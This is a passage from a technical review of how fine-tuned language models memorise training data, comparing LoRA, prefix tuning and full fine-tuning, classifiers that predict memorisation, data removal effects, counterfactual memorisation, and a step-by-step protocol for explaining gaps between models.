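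This contradicts a 2022 study by Mireshghallah, Uniyal and colleagues, which found that training only the output layer caused the most memorisation among models with the same perplexity. Wang and Li attribute the disagreement to how memorisation was measured, since the 2022 study used membership inference and canary exposure scores. That can't be the whole explanation, because Hou and colleagues also used membership inference and found less memorisation with output-layer training than with full fine-tuning. The two 2025 studies also compared models after equal numbers of passes over the fine-tuning data, rather than at equal perplexity.

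### Methods matched on performance

Marek, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models*, trained Pythia 1B to a similar validation loss with each method. They then compared each text's loss under the fine-tuned model with its loss under the base model. These are the membership AUCs for two corpora unlike Pythia's pretraining data, without any added privacy protection:

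| Method | Numbers trained | Chat conversations | German Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 1 billion | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Output layer only | 100 million | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Prefix tuning | 130 million | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| LoRA | 1 million | 0.51 | 0.82 |

When the methods performed about equally well, training only the output layer leaked about as much as full fine-tuning. LoRA leaked less, as *SOFT* (2025) also found for Pythia 6.9B when both methods reached the same performance. But LoRA's advantage depended on the attack. A stronger attack, which used a second model fine-tuned on similar data, raised LoRA's AUC to 0.86 on the conversations and 1.00 on German Wikipedia. On corpora similar to the pretraining data, that attack identified training texts almost perfectly for all four methods.

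The high AUC for prefix tuning conflicts with Hou and colleagues' finding that prompt-based methods memorise little. The likely reason is that the two studies trained very different numbers of parameters, so the label "prompt-based" is a poor guide to how much a model memorises. Hou and colleagues used five extra positions, or about 1.3 million parameters in Llama 2 7B (0.02% of the model). Marek and colleagues trained 130 million, or 13% of their model. *LoRA-Leak* (2025) suggests the same explanation, having found very little leakage from prompt tuning with only 82,000 trained parameters.

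### How much an adapter can store

Tan and colleagues measured storage directly by training models on random sequences of tokens. A model can't predict random tokens from general knowledge, so any improvement in its predictions must come from memorisation. On a base model with 2.2 million weights, full fine-tuning stored 3.95 bits per trained parameter, a rank-16 LoRA adapter 3.40 and prompt tuning 0.19. The totals were about 8.7 million bits for full fine-tuning, 670,000 for LoRA and 7,000 for prompt tuning.

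The adapter's location also affects memorisation. Adapters of the same size stored 3.06 bits per trained number in the MLP layers, which process each token separately, and 2.03 in the attention layers, which combine information from different tokens. On Qwen2.5 0.5B, the figures were 2.27 and 0.53. Hou and colleagues saw a difference in the same direction on Llama 2 7B, where moving the adapter from the attention layers to what they call the projection layers raised the AUC on one task from 0.73 to 0.78.

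A higher rank gives an adapter more capacity, and *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* (2026) found that memorisation rose with rank when the data stayed the same. In ordinary fine-tuning, however, more capacity doesn't always lead to more leakage. When Szep and colleagues increased the rank from 8 to 64 on the discharge summaries, the model produced 849 names at both ranks in 32 sampled attempts per prompt, though the number of different names rose from 165 to 199.

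Even a very small adapter can store a lot of text. Tan and colleagues' rank-1 adapter for Qwen2.5 1.5B stored about 2.3 million bits. Borkar and colleagues measured a perplexity of 18 for this model on unseen web pages. At that perplexity, a 50-token ending takes about 50 × log₂ 18 = 208 bits, so the adapter could hold roughly 11,000 such endings. In Borkar and colleagues' experiments, the model memorised only about 340 of every million web sequences.

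Tan and colleagues needed about 160 passes over the random sequences to store that much, while Borkar and colleagues made one pass over their corpus. When LoRA leads to little memorisation in ordinary fine-tuning, a likely reason is that the adapter changes too slowly to fill its capacity. If so, a higher learning rate or more passes could remove much of LoRA's apparent advantage.

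## Telling the explanations apart

Two fine-tuned models can memorise their corpora at different rates because one corpus contains more text that is easy to memorise, or because one model memorises the same kind of text more readily than the other. A developer can look for easily memorised text before training, but how readily a model memorises it also depends on how many copies the corpus contains, the training settings and the rest of the corpus.

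### Share and probability

Suppose someone sorts the sequences in a corpus into kinds, such as form letters, licence notices and ordinary prose. If *sₖ* is the share of the corpus that belongs to kind *k*, and *pₖ* is the probability that the model memorises a sequence of that kind, then

$$\text{memorisation rate}=\sum_k s_k\,p_k$$

For example, suppose a model memorises 40% of the form letters in its corpus and nothing else. If form letters make up 0.05% of the corpus, the overall memorisation rate is 0.02%. If they make up 10%, the rate is 4%, which is 200 times higher even though the model memorises the same share of form letters. The same two rates would result if form letters made up 10% of both corpora but the model memorised 0.2% of them in one run and 40% in the other.

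When both quantities differ, the gap divides into two parts. For a single kind of text in corpora A and B,

$$s_Ap_A-s_Bp_B=(s_A-s_B)\,\frac{p_A+p_B}{2}+(p_A-p_B)\,\frac{s_A+s_B}{2}$$

If form letters make up 10% of model A's fine-tuning corpus and 2% of model B's, and the chance of memorising each letter is 40% for A and 10% for B, then the models memorise form letters amounting to 4% and 0.2% of their corpora. The difference in the share of form letters accounts for 2.0 of the 3.8 percentage points between them, and the difference in the chance of memorising each letter accounts for the other 1.8.

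The result depends on how the kinds are defined. Having 500 copies of each letter raises the probability if the kind is "form letters", but counts as a difference in share if the kind is "form letters with 500 copies". A useful rule is to define kinds only by properties that a sequence would keep in another corpus, such as its wording and how well the base model predicts it. The effects of copies and timing then count towards the probability.

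### A classifier that uses only the base model

The memorisation classifier in Borkar and colleagues' six-corpus study sorts sequences using six features computed before any fine-tuning: how far zlib can compress the sequence, the base model's perplexity on it, how much the loss varies from token to token, the size of the gradient, and how much one training step lowers the loss, both in absolute terms and relative to the starting loss.

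They then fine-tune the base model once, record which sequences it memorises, and train the classifier to predict those outcomes from the features. The classifier combines many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. Before training it, they remove exact duplicates, near-duplicates and sequences that the base model could already complete. Memorised sequences are rare, so they train the classifier on all of them and three times as many unmemorised ones.

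For Pythia, the classifier's AUC on held-out sequences from the corpus used to train the classifier ranged from 0.900 for WildChat to 0.999 for PG-19. When the team trained it on one corpus and tested it on another, the AUC was between 0.907 and 0.998, except in tests on WildChat, where it was between 0.765 and 0.849. The average AUC was somewhat lower for Qwen (0.916) and Llama (0.876).

Successful transfer suggests that the corpora share some causes of memorisation. If models memorised code for reasons peculiar to code, a classifier trained on web pages would rank code sequences poorly. But the shared cause need not be one of the six features, because a method can forecast an outcome accurately without explaining it, as Biderman and colleagues point out. People often copy the kind of text that the base model learns easily, so the features could partly reflect how often text is repeated.

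The weaker results on WildChat fit this view. The classifier has no feature that counts duplicates in the fine-tuning corpus, and these counts were especially good at identifying the conversations that models memorised.

### Why a high AUC does not mean equal probabilities

AUC measures only whether memorised sequences rank above unmemorised ones. Suppose a classifier labels 1% of each of two corpora as risky. In corpus A, the model memorises 40% of the risky sequences and 0.04% of the rest. In corpus B, it memorises a tenth as many of each, 4% and 0.004%. The overall memorisation rates are 0.44% and 0.044%, but the AUC is 0.95 in both cases. A classifier can therefore transfer well between two corpora even if the model memorises every kind of text ten times as often in one of them.

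Training on one memorised sequence for every three unmemorised ones also removes information about how common memorisation is. To turn a score *q* from such a classifier into a probability for a corpus with memorisation rate *r*, one has to correct the odds:

$$\text{odds of memorisation}=\frac{q}{1-q}\times\frac{3r}{1-r}$$

A score of 0.9 corresponds to a probability of about 0.5% if the corpus's rate is 0.02%, and about 53% if the rate is 4%.

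The results for Pythia show that a classifier can rank examples well even when few of those it ranks highest are memorised. The classifier had a higher AUC on web pages (0.997) than on conversations (0.900). But in a second sample from each corpus, Pythia had memorised only 0.9% of the web pages ranked in the top 1%, compared with 28.2% of the conversations ranked in the top 1%. The classifier found almost all the memorised web pages, but there were only about 90 among the 10,000 it ranked highest.

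These hit rates show that WildChat has many more high-risk sequences. Pythia memorised 14.6% of the 100,000 highest-ranked conversations, but only 5.7% of the 1,000 highest-ranked web pages. We can't tell from the rates whether the conversations are risky because of their wording or because the corpus repeats them. Repetition probably contributes, given the overlap results described earlier.

A more direct test would be to score the sequences in both corpora with one classifier, group them by score, and compare the share memorised in each group between the two corpora. If the shares matched, the gap between the corpora would come from how many sequences fall into each group. If they differed, something outside the six features would be making memorisation more likely in one corpus. Borkar and colleagues do not report this comparison.

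### Removing the riskiest sequences

Borkar and colleagues did test whether removing the sequences that the classifier ranks highest reduces memorisation. They fine-tuned Qwen-2.5 1.5B on each full corpus, on versions without the top-ranked 1%, 5% or 10%, and on a version without a random 10%. These are the memorisation rates:

| Corpus | Full corpus | Random 10% removed | Top 1% removed | Top 5% removed | Top 10% removed |
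|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Stack (code) | 3.72% | 3.65% | 3.04% | 2.02% | 1.87% |
| WildChat (conversations) | 4.87% | 4.54% | 4.32% | 3.55% | 2.90% |
| OpenWebMath (mathematics) | 0.86% | 0.85% | 0.45% | 0.15% | 0.01% |
| PG-19 (books) | 0.072% | 0.067% | 0.003% | 0% | 0% |
| FineWeb (web pages) | 0.039% | 0.040% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Removing the top-ranked 10% of sequences halved the rate on The Stack and cut it by 40% on WildChat, while removing a random 10% hardly changed it. The reduction therefore came from which sequences the team removed, not from the smaller corpus. Perplexity on unseen text rose by at most 1.6%, so the models hadn't simply learned less.

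The experiment shows that a small, identifiable part of each corpus accounts for much of the memorisation. It doesn't show why the model memorised that part, because the removed sequences could be both easy to learn and heavily repeated. It also doesn't test whether the corpora differ mainly in their share of risky text, because removing 10% of FineWeb takes out far more sequences than the model memorised, while removing 10% of WildChat leaves many risky conversations behind. To test that, researchers would have to fine-tune again on samples from both corpora with the same mix of risk scores.

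Removal can also affect the sequences that stay. If it didn't, the rate after removing the top 10% would be

$$\frac{b+m\,(1-R)}{0.9}$$

where *b* is the rate at which the base model could already complete the text, *m* is the rate of memorisation during fine-tuning, and *R* is the share of memorised sequences that the top 10% contains. The classifier's results on the second sample give approximate values for all three, assuming that text the base model could complete stayed in the corpus.

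| Corpus | *b* | *m* | *R* | Expected rate | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Stack | 1.7% | 2.0% | 86% | 2.2% | 1.87% |
| WildChat | 0.3% | 4.6% | 37% | 3.5% | 2.90% |

Both actual rates are lower than expected. A likely reason is that some of the removed sequences had near-copies among those that stayed, so the model trained on these passages less often. Removing a random tenth of WildChat would have the same effect on a smaller scale, because it takes out about a tenth of the copies of each repeated passage while leaving the mix of text almost unchanged. The rate fell by 7% after that removal.

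The calculation also suggests that nearly everything Qwen still reproduced from The Stack was text the base model could already complete. That text made up about 1.7% of the full corpus, or 1.9% of the sequences that remained. Running the base model on the remaining sequences would test this.

### When the rest of the corpus changes the probability

Removing risky examples can also make others more vulnerable. Carlini, Papernot and colleagues (2022), in *The Privacy Onion Effect*, found this in image classifiers trained on 50,000 pictures. Their membership attack identified 1.5% of the training pictures while wrongly flagging 0.01% of unseen ones. Excluding the 5,000 most exposed pictures from the count lowered the 1.5% to 0.1%. But when they removed those pictures from the training set and retrained, the attack identified 0.6% of the rest, because pictures that had been safe were now exposed.

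Language models show a similar effect. Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, inserted email addresses into Wikipedia text, each one once, and fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on it. They prompted the model with 25,000 random snippets from the web, removed every address it produced from the text, and fine-tuned again from the base model. The new model produced addresses that the first one hadn't. After four rounds, the same prompts produced no more addresses.

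Retraining can change the output by chance, so the team also trained five fresh models without removing anything. The models trained after removal revealed more new addresses than these five did. The newly revealed addresses had low perplexity under the original model, which suggests they were already close to being memorised.

The team also tested the effect of adding addresses. They trained ten models, giving the first a tenth of the addresses, the second two tenths, and so on. With top-*k* sampling, the model trained on all the addresses produced over seven times as many addresses from the first tenth as the model trained on that tenth alone. Both counts cover the same addresses, so the difference must lie in the probability of extracting them and not in their share of the corpus.

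This is weaker evidence about memorisation than it seems, because a model trained on more addresses may write addresses more often in response to a random prompt. It could therefore reproduce more of the ones in its training data without having learned them any better. Prompting both models with the text that preceded each address in training would avoid this.

Another experiment gives clearer evidence that particular overlapping text matters. Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues saved models at intervals during training and found 177 addresses that became extractable only some time after the model had trained on them. Each time, they went back to the previous saved model, removed text containing the names in those addresses from the next stretch of training data, and trained again. The new models no longer produced 167 of the 177. Text about other people with the same names had apparently helped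 make the earlier addresses extractable.

A model may memorise faster if it has memorised other data before. Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, trained models from scratch on random strings of 100 ones and zeros, then switched to a new set of strings. The models learned the new set faster than the first, and the largest one-layer model memorised some of the new strings after seeing them once. The strings had no shared content, so the models must have learned something reusable about storing sequences.

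If fine-tuning has the same effect, a corpus full of repeated, unpredictable strings could make a model memorise the rest of the corpus more readily. But these models started from random weights and trained only on random strings. A pretrained language model has already memorised a great deal, so a single fine-tuning run may add little to its ability to memorise.

### Counterfactual memorisation

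Counterfactual memorisation measures what one text contributed to a model. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, define it for a text *x* as

$$\text{mem}(x)=\text{average performance on }x\text{ with }x\text{ in training}-\text{average performance on }x\text{ without it}$$

They measured performance as the share of tokens in the text that the model predicts correctly. They trained 400 models on each corpus rather than a single pair, because chance differences between two training runs can be larger than the effect of one text. Each model trained on a random quarter of the documents, so about 100 models had trained on any given document and about 300 had not. This let them use the same 400 models to produce an estimate for every document.

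A few copies of a passage in the corpus are enough to lower its counterfactual memorisation a lot. Suppose a model's loss on a passage is 3.0 without training on it, and each copy halves that loss. The first copy lowers the loss by 1.5, but the fifth lowers it only from 0.19 to 0.09. A passage with five copies therefore has about a sixteenth of the counterfactual memorisation of a unique one, although the model predicts it much better.

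In *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025) observed this in fine-tuned models. They fine-tuned 1,000 copies of GPT-Neo 1.3B, each on a random half of a set of questions and answers. Most records were unique, but 100 came in five versions whose answers differed by a token or two.

| Type of record | Fall in loss from training on the record | Similarity of output to the true answer (BLEU) |
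|---|---|---|
| Unique | 1.410 | 0.070 |
| Five versions | 0.495 | 0.363 |

The model memorised the unique records almost three times as strongly as the repeated ones by the counterfactual measure, but it reproduced the repeated answers about five times as accurately when prompted with the questions. The results differ because the counterfactual measure uses models trained without a given version as the comparison. Each version had an even chance of being in a training set, so 94% of those models had trained on at least one of the other four.

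Zhang and colleagues also found that, among about 38,000 news articles with near-duplicates, those with more near-duplicates had lower counterfactual memorisation, with a correlation of −0.39. A corpus with many form letters could therefore rank above one with many unusual documents on the verbatim test but below it on counterfactual memorisation.

A version that uses less compute needs only two models. In *TRAP*, Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026) split a corpus randomly into halves and fine-tune the same base model on each. For each token of a passage in the first half, they subtract the second model's log-probability from the first model's. This removes what both models learned and leaves what is specific to one half.

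Copies create the same problem here, because if a passage has one copy elsewhere in the corpus, that copy has a 50% chance of landing in the other half. With five other copies, the chance that at least one lands there is 97%. Both models may then reproduce the passage, and the difference between them will be close to zero. Keeping all near-duplicates of a passage in the same half would prevent this.

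### An order for the comparisons

Suppose two models fine-tuned from the same base have very different memorisation rates. The following comparisons test the explanations one at a time, and each keeps the changes made in the earlier ones.

1. Use the same measure for both models, with the same prefix and ending lengths, decoding method and rule for counting duplicates. If the gap closes, it came from the measurement. The sample also has to be large enough. At a rate of 0.015%, a test of 10,000 randomly chosen sequences would find no memorised text at all about 22% of the time.

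2. Retrain with the same budget, including the number of passes, batch size and learning-rate schedule. If the gap closes, the amount or intensity of training caused it. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found that memorisation kept rising after validation loss reached its minimum, until about ten times as many passes, and that it was higher with smaller corpora and higher learning rates. It is therefore worth comparing the models both after equal passes and at their lowest validation loss.

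3. Run the base model on the same prompts and leave out every sequence it completes. If this closes the gap, the base model already knew the text. Near-complete matches need checking too.

4. Remove exact duplicates from each corpus and fine-tune again. New documents from the same source should replace them, because otherwise the same number of steps would mean more passes over what is left. A smaller gap would point to exact copies.

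5. Remove near-duplicates as well, including repeated passages within otherwise different documents, and replace them in the same way. If the gap closes only now, altered copies were responsible.

6. If the training tasks differ, swap the targets while keeping each model's inputs, and train the same set of weights in both. If the model with the lower rate now memorises more, the task was at least part of the cause.

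7. Repeat each comparison with new random seeds. If the gap between two corpora is no larger than the gap between two runs on the same corpus, it may be due to chance.

The effect of changing the training target can vary between experiments. In one, Borkar and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5 1.5B on The Stack to match the probabilities of a larger fine-tuned model instead of predicting the actual next token. It memorised 3.70% of the sequences, almost the same as the 3.72% under ordinary training.

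Ustaomeroglu and colleagues trained models on the same set of synthetic job applications but varied the rule for calculating each applicant's "portal number" from details in the file. When the rule was easy, models learned it and had memorised almost nothing by the time validation loss reached its minimum. They memorised more when the rule was too hard to learn, because the only way to reduce the loss was to connect each number with an applicant.

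The order in which researchers test the explanations affects how much of the gap each one appears to explain. Suppose a model completes 4% of its corpus, and 1 percentage point of that consists of licence notices that are both duplicated and already known to the base model. Researchers who subtract the base model's completions first will attribute that percentage point to pretraining, while those who remove duplicates first will attribute it to duplication. Checking the measure and the base model first takes less compute because neither check requires retraining, but researchers should still report the overlap between pretraining and duplication instead of assigning it to whichever they tested first.

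A gap that remains after all seven steps could come from corpus homogeneity, from the way other texts affect memorisation, or from a larger share of text that is easy to memorise even without copies. Planting the same new passages in both corpora, the same number of times and at the same points in training, would help to distinguish these explanations. If the models memorise the planted passages equally often, the gap probably comes from the share of easily memorised text. If one model memorises more of them, something about the rest of its corpus makes memorisation more likely.
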